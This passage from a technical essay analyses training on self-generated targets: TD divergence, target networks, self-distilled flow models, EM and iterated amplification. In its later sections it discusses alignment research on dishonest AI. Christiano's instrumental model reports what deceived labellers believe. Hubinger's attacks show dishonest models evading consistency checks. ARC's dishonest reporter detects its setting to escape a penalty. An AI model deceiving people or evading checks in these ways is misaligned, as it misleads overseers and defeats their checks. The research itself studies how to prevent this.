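The guarantee can fail when the data come from somewhere else, as they do when an analyst evaluates one policy from recordings of another. The smallest example has two states and a single parameter w. The first state has estimated value w, the second has 2w, the first always leads to the second, and all rewards are zero. The correct answer is w = 0. If training updates only the first state, each step gives

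w ← w + α(2γw − w) = (1 + α(2γ − 1))w

When γ is above ½, w grows without limit. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, it grows by 8 per cent a step, from 1 to about 2,200 in a hundred steps. This is the linear example with a = 2γ and b = 0. Raising the first estimate by 1 raises the second by 2, so the target rises by 2γ, which is more than the first estimate rose.

This example combines three ingredients known together as the "deadly triad": function approximation, meaning that states share parameters; bootstrapping, the use of the model's own estimates in its targets; and off-policy training, on data whose frequencies don't match those of the policy being evaluated. Removing any one of them stops the divergence here. With a separate parameter for each state, the second state's estimate stays fixed and the first's converges to γ times it. Without bootstrapping, the target is the actual total reward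 of zero, and each update multiplies w by 1 − α. Training becomes on-policy if the process alternates between the two states and training follows it. The second state's updates then counteract the first's, and a pair of small updates changes w by about α(4γ − 5)w, which moves it toward zero for every γ below 1. The triad doesn't always cause divergence, since w also converges under the original scheme when γ is below ½.

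Training can diverge even without the two-state example's shortage of parameters, as Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows. It has seven states and eight parameters. Six of the states have estimated values w₀ + 2wᵢ, the seventh has 2w₀ + w₇, every state leads to the seventh, and all rewards are zero. The parameters can represent any set of values for the seven states, including the correct one. Training updates all seven states equally often, although the process itself would stay in the seventh once it got there.

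If the six states start with a common estimate u, they keep a common estimate, and only u and the seventh state's estimate v need tracking. With small steps they follow

du/ds = −10u + (12γ − 2)v
dv/ds = −12u + (17γ − 5)v

The eigenvalues of this system add up to 17γ − 15, the sum of its diagonal entries. If γ is above 15/17, or about 0.88, the sum is positive, so at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part and the estimates diverge. For γ = 0.99, the eigenvalues are about 1.67 and 0.16. The estimates diverge because raising the six estimates towards their target also raises the parameter w₀, which counts double in the seventh state's estimate and therefore in the target. Wu and colleagues prove that temporal-difference learning converges, given a small enough step, when the states' feature vectors are orthogonal, so that updating one estimate doesn't change the others.

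Baird's remedy, which used the full gradient, removes the divergence in his example. But when the next state is random, updating from a single sampled transition generally leads to a different solution from that of the projected Bellman equation.

### Lagged targets

Deep reinforcement learning more often keeps the stop-gradient step and slows down the targets with a target network, the frozen copy that training refreshes every K steps. In the linear example, the error after one block of K steps is

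(a + (1 − η)^K(1 − a))e

For K = 1 this is the stop-gradient rule, and as K grows it approaches full retraining. With a = −2 and η = 0.1, training converges for K up to 10 and diverges for larger K. K = 4 is close to ideal, leaving about 3 per cent of the error after each block. With a = 2, training does not converge for any K.

Baird's example behaves in the opposite way to the a = −2 case. The model can fit any targets exactly, so full retraining sets every estimate to γv, and the error shrinks by the factor γ each round. The lag gives the six states' own parameters time to fit the targets before the rise in w₀ feeds back into them. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01 per sweep through the states, training diverges if the copy is refreshed every 11 sweeps or fewer and converges if every 12 or more. In the two-state example, full retraining multiplies w by 2γ, and training diverges for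 every K when γ is above ½.

Wu and colleagues recently generalised this pattern by treating the one-step, lagged and fully retrained versions as different iterative methods for solving the same linear equations. They construct cases where small steps converge and full retraining doesn't, as well as the reverse, although practitioners had often assumed that full retraining was safer. They also prove that if small steps converge, any fixed lag converges too, given a small enough step size. The safe step size may shrink as the lag grows. For a = −2, it must be below 0.67 with no lag and below about 0.011 when K = 100.

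Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, studies a harder case, in which the target uses the value of whichever action currently looks best. The matrix that multiplies the error can then change whenever that action changes. Lee's test requires errors to shrink under every possible sequence of these matrices. If full retraining passes, training converges to the exact fixed point for every sufficiently long lag. If one-step updating passes but full retraining fails, convergence is guaranteed only for short lags. If both fail, training may still converge at an intermediate lag, but the theory does not identify one. Failing the test doesn't prove that training diverges, because the worst sequence may never occur.

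These results are for linear models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Fellows and colleagues (2023) proved that a long enough lag also stabilises non-linear models trained off-policy. Wu and colleagues add that this result assumes conditions under which full retraining converges, a qualification the survey leaves out. The two-state example shows why some such assumption is necessary. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reaches the same view for a related estimation problem, where target networks make training steadier but don't prevent linear models from failing on off-policy data.

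In the running-average version, the copy moves a small fraction β of the way towards the model at each step. Researchers often call the copy a teacher and the model that trains on its outputs a student. Lee proves that if full retraining passes his test, training converges for every sufficiently small positive β. It does not converge when β is zero, because the teacher never moves.

In the linear example, averaging converges for more values of a than periodic copying does. When β is much smaller than η, the student stays close to the best reply to its teacher, and the teacher takes small steps towards that reply. Each step multiplies the teacher's error by about 1 − β(1 − a), which is below 1 whenever a is below 1. At a = −2, a slow average therefore converges, while a long freeze followed by a full copy overshoots. Neither method converges at a = 2. With several parameters, a slow average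 converges when every eigenvalue of M has a real part below 1, whereas full retraining needs every eigenvalue to have an absolute value below 1.

Lag also slows learning, because updates rely on outdated estimates. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this to aiming at a moving target with delayed coordinates, and proposes favouring updates on which the current and lagged estimates agree. Lee's formulas quantify the slowdown in the simplest setting, where every state-action pair has its own table entry and lag is unnecessary. Every K updates multiply the worst-case error by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)^K. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, halving the error takes about 69 updates without lag, 103 when K = 10 and 660 when K = 100.

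### Generative models that produce their own targets

Some recent image, text and robot-control models also train on targets they produce themselves, usually to make generation faster. A flow-matching model turns random noise into data by following a velocity field, a rule for which way to move from each point. It learns the field from real examples and then typically needs about ten small steps to generate one output. To generate in a single step, it has to learn where the whole path ends, and getting that information from the model's own path takes the least computation.

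*SnapFlow* (Luan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for π0.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. On half the training samples, the model learns the velocity field from recorded actions. On the other half, the current model, rather than a lagged copy, takes two steps along its own field. Training then fits a single jump to the average of the two velocities, with a stop-gradient on the target.

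Luan and colleagues recognise that such a target might be unstable and report the size of the gradient over the first 5,000 updates. It peaked at 7.48 at update 650 and did not diverge. This is weak evidence of stability, because the full run had 30,000 updates and the release kept only summary figures for the early period. Training also clipped both the gradients and the targets, which limits how violently it could diverge. The finished model's performance is better evidence that training produced a useful result. It succeeded in 98.75 per cent of 400 simulated trials with one step, against 97.75 per cent for the original model with ten. The difference is only four trials, so it supports a claim of equal performance more than one of improvement.

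The method's structure also gives a reason to expect convergence. The single jump learns from the velocity field, which learns from recorded actions, so information flows mostly one way. The jump affects the velocity field only because the two share weights. Without the recorded actions, the self-generated targets would not determine the answer, because a model that outputs the same velocity everywhere matches its own two-step average perfectly. When Luan and colleagues removed the recorded actions, the mean squared error on 500 held-out samples rose from 0.0077 to 0.0115, worse than the 0.0093 from training on recorded actions alone. The model didn't collapse to a constant, presumably because it started from a well-trained field and the training run was too limited to move it far.

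Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-Point Flows*, measure convergence more directly, though to a different kind of fixed point. Their language models take a noisy text x and an earlier guess z at the clean text, and return a better guess. Feeding each guess back into the trained model D gives the iteration z ← D(x, z). The weights don't change during this iteration, so a fixed point is a guess that the model returns unchanged, rather than a model that retraining leaves unchanged. During training, the guess is only an input, and the target is the real text.

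For two such models, ELF and LangFlow, Yoo and colleagues estimated the fixed point with 200 damped iterations, each moving only part of the way to the new guess. They found that the distance to this estimate fell steadily under undamped iteration. The quality of the text, measured by its perplexity under a separate language model, also improved without a loss of variety. After 100 iterations, starting from a blank guess and starting from the previous step's guess gave the same trade-off between quality and variety, as one would expect if both led to the same fixed point. Their theorem assumes that the trained D is a contraction. The measurements are consistent with this assumption on the texts they tested, but do not establish it in general.

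Yoo and colleagues then train a second model, partly on its own outputs, to produce text in fewer steps. One term of its loss requires a long jump to agree with two shorter ones, with a stop-gradient on the shorter jumps. A constant output would also satisfy this term, so a second term ties the shortest jumps to the fixed points of the first model, which is now frozen. The second model reaches a perplexity of 114 in one step, compared with 168 for an earlier model of the same type. Yoo and colleagues prove that a model with zero loss satisfies both conditions, but they don't analyse whether gradient training reaches zero loss. Neither they nor Luan and colleagues report the eigenvalues needed to test the stability of the weights directly.

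## Why are these equations harder to reason about than an ordinary loss?

With an ordinary loss, a researcher can say a lot about the outcome of training without following the training itself. The loss falls at each step, it ranks the possible outcomes, its minima don't depend on the algorithm, and training can be roughly described as a search for the simplest model that fits. When the targets depend on the current model, none of these properties is guaranteed unless the procedure has some special structure.

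### What an ordinary loss provides

If the gradient of a fixed loss doesn't change too abruptly and the step size η is small enough, every gradient step satisfies

L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) − (η/2)‖∇L(θₜ)‖²

A loss that starts at 1 and cannot go below 0 can fall by at most 1 during training. With η = 0.1, the squared gradients therefore add up to at most 20, however long the run, so the gradient must shrink towards zero. Training also can't cycle, because the loss would have to rise back to an earlier value. In self-referential training, a small step still lowers the loss against the current targets. But then the targets change, and the loss against the new ones may be higher than it was before the step.

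The loss also fails to rank outcomes, which matters more in practice. The earlier model, which answers "yes" with probability p and trains on the majority vote among three of its own answers, has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1. The squared error between the model and its target is zero at all three. If the correct answer is "yes", a model that is always right (p = 1) therefore gets the same score as one that is always wrong (p = 0). Scoring each model on the other's targets doesn't rank them either, because each does better on its own targets.

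The loss at a fixed point measures how consistent a model is with itself, so a falling training curve doesn't show that the model is becoming more accurate. A model that starts almost undecided, with a 0.49 probability of giving the right answer, ends with zero loss and gives the wrong answer every time. A designer can detect this only with evidence from outside the loop, such as answers that people have checked.

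Neural networks trained on fixed data also reach different solutions depending on the starting point and the optimiser, but the designer can compare those solutions on a common loss. When the objective depends on the current model, the algorithm can determine whether training converges at all, as it does in the linear example with a = −2. A full description of training then has to include the update rule and the number of steps between target refreshes, as well as the loss and the data.

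Viewing training as a search for simplicity gives the wrong prediction for self-imitation. On this view, many models fit a given dataset, and training tends to find one with a short description. A more careful version treats training as a random draw from a prior, a probability distribution that favours simple models, restricted to the models with low loss. Gradient descent doesn't literally work like this, but researchers can use the view to make predictions. For self-imitation, it predicts a trivial model, such as one that always produces the same text, because that is the simplest model that fits. But training leaves a complex model unchanged, apart from sampling noise.

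### A test for a potential function

A self-referential procedure may still have a potential function, a single quantity Φ that every training step moves downhill on, so that F(θ) = −∇Φ(θ) in the notation of the differential equation for stop-gradient training. Training would then decrease Φ as it decreases an ordinary loss, though Φ would usually differ from the loss that the training software reports.

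The test for one comes from elementary calculus. If F is minus the gradient of Φ, then the rate at which the i-th component of F changes with the j-th parameter is −∂²Φ/∂θⱼ∂θᵢ. The order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function, so

∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂θᵢ for every pair i and j

In other words, the Jacobian must be symmetric. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric throughout a region without holes, a potential exists there.

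In the Jacobian of stop-gradient training, −(H + C), the matrix H is always symmetric, so the Jacobian is symmetric exactly when C, the response of the targets to the model, is symmetric. For a squared error in the parameters, this requires parameter 1 to affect the target for parameter 2 exactly as much as parameter 2 affects the target for parameter 1, and likewise for every other pair. A model with a million parameters has about 500 billion such pairs, and the usual ways of constructing targets do not ensure that the effects are equal in all of them.

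A single parameter leaves nothing to compare, so one-parameter examples always pass. In the linear example, stop-gradient steps go downhill on

Φ(θ) = ½(1 − a)θ² − bθ

This differs from L(θ, θ) and may not have a minimum. When a = 2, it curves downwards, and training follows it to infinity. If a potential exists, training decreases it, but training may still converge to a bad model or never converge.

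### A target a quarter turn away

The simplest failure has two parameters, θ = (x, y). Let J rotate a vector a quarter turn anticlockwise, so that J(x, y) = (−y, x), and let the target be θ + Jθ. The direction from θ to its target is then always at right angles to the line joining θ to the origin. A fixed point requires Jθ = 0, so the only fixed point is θ = 0.

For the loss ½‖θ' − (θ + Jθ)‖², the differential equation for stop-gradient training is

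dx/ds = −y, dy/ds = x

The squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2yx = 0, so the model circles the origin, the only fixed point, forever. No potential function can exist, because it would have to decrease all the way around the circle and still return to its starting value. The field also fails the symmetry test, since ∂F₁/∂y = −1 and ∂F₂/∂x = 1.

Finite steps do worse because they move the model away from the origin. A step of size η is at right angles to the line from the origin, so by Pythagoras's theorem it multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, one revolution takes about 63 steps and leaves the model 37 per cent further out. With η = 0.01, a revolution takes about 628 steps and adds only 3 per cent. Step sizes of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on limit the distance to about 1.9 times the original, but the model keeps circling, more and more slowly. Full retraining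 jumps straight to the target and multiplies the distance by √2 each time, so after eight rounds the model has made one revolution and is 16 times as far from the origin as when it started.

One step shows how this can happen even though each update reduces the loss it was computed from. At (1, 0) the target is (1, 1) and the loss is 0.5. A step with η = 0.1 moves the model to (1, 0.1), which lowers the loss against the old target to 0.405. But the new target is (0.9, 1.1), and the loss against it is 0.505. With very small steps the loss would stay almost constant at 0.5. Someone watching a plot of the loss might conclude that training had converged, even though the parameters never stop moving.

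The eigenvalues here are i and −i. Their real parts are zero, so the stability test from the previous section is inconclusive. Adding a slight pull towards the origin, so that the target is θ + Jθ − 0.1θ, changes the eigenvalues to −0.1 ± i, and training then spirals inwards if the steps are small enough. Ordinary gradient descent never has complex eigenvalues near a minimum, because the Hessian is symmetric and so has only real ones. Two players who each adjust their own strategy in a game can circle in the same way.

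### Temporal-difference learning has no potential

Etienne Barnard showed in 1993 that the usual form of temporal-difference learning isn't gradient descent on any function, although it looks like gradient descent on a squared error and researchers first derived it along those lines. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) gives the argument for linear models using the symmetry test. If the update were the gradient of a function, that function's second derivatives would depend on the order of differentiation, which is impossible.

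A process that cycles through three states, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, shows how the average update can fail to be the gradient of a loss. Each state has its own estimated value. The average update to v₁ is proportional to r₁ + γv₂ − v₁, and the average update to v₂ is proportional to r₂ + γv₃ − v₂. Raising v₂ therefore changes the first update, but raising v₁ has no effect on the second. This asymmetry arises because each state's estimate is updated using the estimate for the state that follows it in time. If the process moved between each pair of states equally often in both directions, the matrix of these effects would be symmetric and the average update would be a gradient.

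*Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) remarks that the absence of an objective makes the theoretical analysis "rather subtle". The three-state process nevertheless converges, as does any linear model that trains on a run of the process it is evaluating. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain this by finding a function that the method almost descends. Let g(θ) be the average update direction and θ* the fixed point. From their main theorem it follows that

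(θ* − θ)·g(θ) = (1 − γ)‖V_θ − V_θ*‖² + γD(V_θ − V_θ*)

where D is half the average squared change in the error from one state to the next. Call the right-hand side f(θ). It is an ordinary bowl-shaped function with its minimum at θ*. The update g(θ) usually points in a different direction from −½∇f(θ), but both make exactly the same progress towards θ*. Many convergence proofs for gradient descent use only that progress, so they carry over almost unchanged. The inequality quoted in the previous section is what remains after dropping the term with D.

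So an update that fails the symmetry test can still decrease some quantity during training. Here, the distance to θ* decreases on average if the steps are small. This distance is less useful than a loss because computing it requires knowing θ*.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) writes out the full Jacobian for a neural network. One part compares how the parameters affect the values of the next and current states, and contains the only term that can make the Jacobian asymmetric. The other part is the current error multiplied by the network's curvature. This part is zero for a linear model, so a network has an additional way of becoming unstable. Liu and Olshevsky note that temporal-difference learning with a nonlinear model can diverge.

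### Making the targets easier

Full-gradient training always has a potential, L(θ, θ). This training works in the quarter-turn example, where L(θ, θ) = ½‖Jθ‖² = ½‖θ‖² and gradient descent goes straight to the origin. In other problems, though, L(θ, θ) may have its minimum in the wrong place, so the full gradient is not always the right choice.

Take the linear loss with a = 0.5 and b = 0, and add a term that depends only on the model in the second slot:

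L(θ', θ) = ½(θ' − 0.5θ)² + 0.25θ

A term like this arises if the targets are noisy and the model affects the amount of noise. For example, if θ is above −2 and the targets have mean 0.5θ and variance 1 + 0.5θ, half the expected squared error is the expression above plus ½.

The added term doesn't affect the choice of θ' for given targets. The best reply is still 0.5θ, the only fixed point is still 0, and both full retraining and small stop-gradient steps still converge to it. But on the diagonal

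L(θ, θ) = 0.125θ² + 0.25θ

and this has its minimum at θ = −1. The model there produces targets with a mean of −0.5 and misses that mean by 0.5. Its loss is nevertheless lower than at the fixed point, because its targets are less noisy. In the noisy version the expected loss is 0.375 at −1 and 0.5 at 0. The full gradient pushes the model towards producing targets that are easy to match, and in this case it pushes hard enough to outweigh matching them well. The coin whose bias depends on the forecast had the same problem.

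A stop-gradient removes this pressure, but it also removes the guarantee that something falls at every step. Reinforcement learning researchers have looked for a way to avoid the pressure and keep the guarantee. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* recommends a different objective for temporal-difference learning, the squared distance between the estimate V_θ and its projected target ΠTV_θ. That distance is zero only at a fixed point, so easier targets bring no advantage in themselves. Gradient temporal-difference methods descend this objective. They need a second set of weights to estimate the gradient, and practitioners rarely use them.

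For any two-slot loss, we can similarly minimise the size of the first-slot gradient, ½‖∇₁L(θ, θ)‖². In the example with the added term, this equals ½(0.5θ)², which has its minimum at 0, as it should. However, this objective doesn't distinguish a best fit from a worst fit, because the first-slot gradient is zero at both. It can also have local minima where that gradient isn't zero. Like the full gradient, it requires derivatives of the targets.

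### Two heads for one question

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a training method intended to produce a model that answers questions honestly. Its success depends on this choice of gradient. In his example, the model receives video from the last few days and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Human labellers supply the correct answers afterwards.

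Two very different models, both containing a detailed model of the world, could do well at this. The intended model predicts what will happen and translates it into ordinary language. The other, which Christiano called the instrumental model, predicts what the labellers will write. The two give the same answers as long as the labellers are right. But if somebody blackmails Alice and hides it from everyone else, the intended model reports the blackmail, while the instrumental model reports what the deceived labellers believe.

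Christiano feared that training would favour the instrumental model because it is simpler. An accurate model of the world already includes the labellers, so predicting them takes little extra machinery, whereas answering honestly requires a full set of rules for turning facts into language. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the world model takes N = 1 trillion bits to describe, the honest translation takes 10,000, and the part that looks up what a labeller would say takes 1,000. The instrumental model therefore takes N + 1,000 bits and the intended model N + 10,000. The difference is tiny relative to N, but under a simplicity prior each extra bit halves a model's probability.

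His remedy was to train both at once, using a network with two heads, or output stages that share the rest of the network. One head gives the honest answer and the other predicts the human answer. Conceptually, training has two stages. The first fixes both heads and about half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. The second fills in the rest of the world model, while requiring the two heads to agree on a set of questions that people answer reliably.

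The condition pays for the honest head. A model of humans drawn at random would hardly ever use language correctly. On Christiano's numbers, about one in 2^10,000 would do so, and these are the ones for which the heads agree. Because the second stage considers only human models that pass the check, it has 10,000 fewer bits left to specify:

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

The two-headed model is now only as complex as the instrumental model alone, which removes the honest head's disadvantage but doesn't favour it. To favour it, Christiano would add questions where ordinary labellers make mistakes that a more careful procedure catches, so that copying the ordinary labellers no longer fits the data.

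In a real network, the consistency check becomes a penalty C(θ) on the average difference between the heads. Training can reduce C as intended, by improving the model of humans until the predicted answers match the honest ones. But it can also simplify the world model until all questions have simple answers, which leaves little room for the heads to differ. In two-slot form, the penalty is C(θ', θ), where θ' predicts the human answers and θ produces the honest ones that serve as targets. Simplifying the world model lowers the penalty through the second slot, as moving to −1 did in the linear example.

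So Christiano suggested a stop-gradient on the honest head, which removes the incentive to simplify the world. He thought the algorithm looked much more likely to work with it, but he was uneasy, writing that "it makes it harder to reason about the algorithm globally" (quoted in Hubinger, 2021, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*).

The bit-counting argument shows why, because it treats training as a draw from a prior under certain conditions and identifies the most probable model without referring to gradients. A stop-gradient therefore has no obvious meaning in it. Once the method includes a stop-gradient, the argument that the honest model needs no more bits than its rival no longer describes the procedure that would actually run. Christiano also worried that stop-gradients had no analogue in program search, an idealised form of training that searches possible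 programs directly, without gradients.

### Turning the stop-gradient into a sampling procedure

Hubinger, who worked on the idea with Christiano, examined it as a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender proposes a prior under which the honest model should win, and the attacker looks for a dishonest model that needs fewer bits under the same prior. A model's bit count includes the bits needed to state a condition but not those needed to satisfy it. The attacker exploits the same rule that makes the consistency check powerful.

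One of the attacks gives a precise example of the incentive to simplify the world. The attacker chooses an event that never occurs in the training data and changes the model of humans so that humans never cause it. Hubinger's example is a person living for a million years. Describing people who choose not to live that long takes far fewer bits than describing how they would behave after a million years. The altered model still fits all the data, and the heads no longer have to agree about the missing event. Hubinger calls this the event-avoidance problem.

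To analyse the stop-gradient as a defence, he translated it into a sampling procedure. The procedure draws one set of parameters for the world model uniformly, without a preference for simple ones. It then draws a new set and applies the consistency check, resampling if the check fails. The check uses the old parameters wherever the designer wants a stop-gradient and the new ones everywhere else. The new parameters can therefore make the check easier to pass only through the parts that should be free to change. This is the two-slot loss with the old parameters in the second slot.

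Under this prior, the honest model gains a factor of two against event avoidance. Hubinger warned that some events might save so many bits that this wouldn't be enough. He suspected that repeating the construction could make the factor as large as needed, but he hadn't done the analysis.

Christiano acknowledged that uniform sampling over models is probably impossible with a neural network, because drawing the weights uniformly still favours simple functions. He hoped that a stop-gradient would have the same effect as uniform sampling, and his intuition was that it should, but he had no strong justification. The factor of two is a reason to doubt it. He expected the stop-gradient to remove the incentive, but the sampling procedure only weakens it, so either the two procedures differ or the stop-gradient achieves less than he hoped.

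Commenters on the post discussed BYOL, an existing method for learning image representations that has a similar gap. In BYOL, a network learns to predict how an older version of itself represents a related image. A network that gives every image the same representation would do this perfectly. One commenter argued that training avoids this collapse because the older version hasn't collapsed at the start, and a network that predicts it well can't have collapsed either. That explains why the network doesn't collapse suddenly, but it could still collapse gradually. If each version kept 99 per cent of the variation in the one before, less than 0.01 per cent would remain after a thousand rounds. The explanation also depends on the algorithm and the starting point, because the loss alone would favour the collapsed network.

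Two other objections to the proposal were more serious than event avoidance. In the original version, the heads must agree on the training data, so the condition contains information about those data. A dishonest model can replace the agreement check with a requirement that its world model predict one half of each input from the other half. This requirement determines much of the world model, so the dishonest model doesn't have to specify that part itself. Checking agreement on all possible inputs avoids this problem but creates another. People can't be expected to answer every conceivable question, so the check has to exempt questions that the modelled humans wouldn't understand. A model can then escape the check altogether by modelling humans who understand nothing, and the stop-gradient doesn't prevent this. Hubinger named this second problem "rocks for brains", and found each problem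 essentially fatal to the version it affects.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, later explored a related idea in a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. In ARC's setting, a predictor forecasts what cameras will show, and a reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. A reporter that imitates humans needs only the forecast video, so it should work with many different predictors, whereas an honest reporter has to fit the internal workings of one. ARC therefore considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. It saw significant promise in this approach when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, but concluded that none of the report's strategies works in the worst case.

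The worst case here is a dishonest reporter that tests whether it is attached to the expected predictor and gives inconsistent answers if it isn't. Like an honest reporter, it works with only one predictor, so it escapes the penalty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for better ideas, and according to its *ELK prize results*, two of the 197 entries proposed penalising any reporter that someone could easily adapt to other predictors. ARC replied that the dishonest reporter could be scrambled to make it hard to adapt. These arguments are about which reporters could exist and don't show that training would find one. When ARC announced the contest, it said such situations may or may not come up in practice.

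Later experiments on honesty have used more direct methods. Anthropic compared several on models that lie or withhold answers, many of them deliberately trained to do so. Variants of fine-tuning for general honesty on unrelated data worked best. The researchers knew the truth in these tests, so the results are weak evidence about questions that people can't check, which were Christiano's concern.

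### Expectation-maximisation

Ordinary tools still work for some self-referential training procedures. Expectation-maximisation, which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin described in its general form in 1977, computes its targets from the current model at every round, yet it never lowers the likelihood of the observed data.

Expectation-maximisation fits models with hidden variables. Suppose a bag holds two types of coin. Type A lands heads 80 per cent of the time and type B 30 per cent. Somebody draws a fresh coin for each toss and reports only that 60 per cent of the tosses were heads. The unknown parameter θ is the proportion of type A coins. If the types were visible, we could estimate θ by counting. Since they are hidden, each step uses the current θ to compute the probability that each toss came from a type A coin, then sets θ to the average of those probabilities. Starting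 from 0.5, θ goes to 0.525, then 0.544, and converges to 0.6, where the predicted share of heads is exactly 60 per cent.

In general, let x be the data, z the hidden variables and p(x, z; θ) the model. The two-slot loss is

L(θ', θ) = −E_{z∼p(z|x;θ)} log p(x, z; θ')

and one round of the method is one round of full retraining on it. The proof that the likelihood p(x; θ) never falls begins with the rule p(x, z; θ') = p(x; θ') p(z|x; θ'). Taking logarithms and averaging over z gives

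log p(x; θ') = −L(θ', θ) − E_{z∼p(z|x;θ)} log p(z|x; θ')

Subtracting the same equation with θ' = θ gives

log p(x; θ') − log p(x; θ) = L(θ, θ) − L(θ', θ) + KL(p(z|x; θ) ‖ p(z|x; θ'))

Because the KL divergence is never negative, if θ' fits the current targets at least as well as θ does, the likelihood of the data rises by at least as much as the fit improves. This holds even if θ' is not the best fit. In the quarter-turn example, by contrast, an improvement against the current target was followed by a higher loss.

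The likelihood also lets us rank the fixed points again. The majority vote had three, and its loss couldn't rank them. The coin problem also has three, at 0, 0.6 and 1. Both 0 and 1 are fixed points because once the model gives one type of coin zero probability, training never raises it. The average log-likelihood per toss is −0.87 at 0, −0.67 at 0.6 and −0.78 at 1, so 0.6 is the best. In larger problems, though, expectation-maximisation often stops at a fixed point that doesn't have the highest likelihood.

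The divergence has zero slope at θ' = θ, so the first-slot gradient of L is exactly the gradient of −log p(x; θ). A stop-gradient step on the two-slot loss is therefore an ordinary gradient step on the likelihood, which means that the procedure passes the symmetry test. Differentiating through the targets would spoil this. On the diagonal,

L(θ, θ) = −log p(x; θ) + H(p(z|x; θ))

where the entropy H measures the remaining uncertainty about the hidden variables. Full-gradient training would favour models that leave little uncertainty about z, whether or not they explain the data. In the coin problem, it would move away from the correct answer of 0.6 and end at θ = 1, where the model is certain that every coin was of type A.

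The guarantee holds because the loss and the targets come from the same probability model and the data x stay fixed. If the targets come from somewhere else, such as a majority vote or a person who consults the model, the subtraction that produced the KL divergence no longer works. A designer would then need a new argument that some quantity decreases.

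## What does training on answers produced with the model's own help converge to?

Iterated amplification is a training method for questions that people can neither answer nor judge well on their own, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. A person works out each answer with the model's help, and the model then trains on that answer. Unlike expectation-maximisation, amplification has no quantity known to improve every round, so any argument about what it converges to has to be based on how the person uses the model.

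Training repeats four steps:

1. The designer draws a question Q from a chosen distribution.
2. A human H thinks of subquestions that would help, such as what each design would cost and which neighbourhoods it would serve badly, and copies of the current model M answer them.
3. H reads the subanswers and writes an answer A to the original question.
4. M trains to produce A directly from Q, without the subquestions.

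At first M's answers are useless, and H can answer only the questions that need no help. M learns those answers. H can then rely on M for simple subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which M then learns to answer too. Christiano and colleagues point out that the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10 per cent better than one copy alone, M can still learn from them.

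Write Amplify(H, M) for the answers that H gives with M's help. In the two-slot loss L(θ', θ), θ is the model that answers the subquestions and θ' is a candidate that tries to match H's final answers. Since H is a person, gradient training takes stop-gradient steps by default. The fixed-point equation is

M = Amplify(H, M)

A model that satisfies it answers every question as H would after consulting copies of that same model.

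### A tree of humans

Christiano had earlier described an ideal version of this process in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he could use the machine. Hugh therefore consults a perfect copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called the process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

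Substituting the fixed-point equation M = Amplify(H, M) into itself gives M = Amplify(H, Amplify(H, M)), and each substitution adds a layer of people to the tree and pushes M one layer further down. If each person has one day and may ask ten questions, ten levels contain about 1.1 billion people, who together do three million years of work. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. A commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

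*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) says that amplification by imitation tends towards HCH as its fixed point, but only in the limit of a perfect predictor, with unlimited data, model size and training time. For a real prediction algorithm P, Christiano defined a different object, HCHᴾ, as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. The people at every level of HCHᴾ read predicted answers, so prediction errors enter at every level, whereas P's prediction of HCH would contain only one layer of error. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to predict less well but to be easier to build, and noted that it can't be more capable than P.

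### Questions that split into easier ones

Suppose H can add two numbers but not a longer list. Given a list of eight, H asks for the sum of each half and adds the two replies. A question has depth 1 if H answers it without help. Otherwise, its depth is one more than that of its deepest subquestion. Summing two numbers has depth 1, summing four has depth 2, and summing eight has depth 3.

A round is exact if M afterwards reproduces every answer that H gave with the previous model's help. M is right about a question if its answer agrees with HCH's, since the argument takes H's way of combining subanswers as given. After one exact round, M is right about all pairs, because H answered those without consulting the previous model. After two, it is right about lists of four, because H received correct sums for both halves. In general, after k exact rounds M is right about every question of depth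 up to k, whatever the starting model. Twenty exact rounds are enough for a list of a million numbers.

So the equation has exactly one solution on such questions, and full retraining reaches it in finitely many rounds. The eigenvalue test from earlier leads to the same conclusion. If M stores a separate answer for each question, errors pass only from easier questions to harder ones. The matrix that multiplies the error in each round then has no eigenvalue other than zero, so some power of it is zero.

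A neural network doesn't store its answers separately, so the guarantee can fail. Suppose M has one parameter, w, and answers a hard question with w and an easy one with 2w, when the correct answer to both is 0. H knows the easy answer, but for the hard question H asks M the easy one and repeats the reply. Training on the hard question alone makes w grow without limit, as in the two-state example of temporal-difference learning. At the same step size, training on the easy question moves w toward 0 four times as strongly as training on the hard question moves it away. With small steps, training on both converges if the easy question makes up more than a fifth of the training. A designer therefore has to train M on the subquestions as well as on the questions of interest, a requirement that Christiano and colleagues also state for their method.

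### Questions that lead back to themselves

If H passes a question Q to a copy of M unchanged and repeats the reply, the equation for that question is M(Q) = M(Q). This is self-imitation, and every answer is a fixed point. The same happens in a longer loop, where H answers question A by asking M question B, answers B by asking C, and answers C by asking A, repeating the reply each time.

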